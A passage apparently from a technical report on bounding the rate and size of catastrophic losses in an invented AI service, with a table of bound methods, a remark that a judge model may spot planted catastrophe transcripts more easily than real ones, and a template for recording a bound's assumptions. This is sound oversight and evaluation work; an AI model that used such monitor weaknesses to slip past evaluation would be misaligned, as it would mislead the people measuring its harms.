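| Normal approximation for the average loss | about 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein upper bound, assumed cap of a million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson interval for the catastrophe rate | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The last column shows what happens when the assumed cap is wrong. The replay shows how billion-unit losses would affect the bound, but not whether they are possible in the real service. Planted transcripts have a similar weakness, since a judge may recognize invented catastrophes more easily than real ones.

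The operator should therefore publish each bound with a record of its assumptions. Kaur's template for reporting test results includes the unit of a trial, the number of events counted in that unit, the correlation within clusters and the detection rate on a positive control. For the average loss in the invented service, the record might read:

- **Sample:** 10,000 sessions, drawn uniformly from the complete log after the sessions ended.
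- **Confidence:** 95% for this day alone, with no allowance for other days or segments.
- **Judge:** recall of at least 80% on planted catastrophes, last measured on the current model and judge versions.
- **Largest loss:** 10,000 units, enforced by the current permission settings for every kind of harm counted.

A new model, judge or permission setting would invalidate the corresponding line, and the operator would have to recheck it before publishing the next bound.
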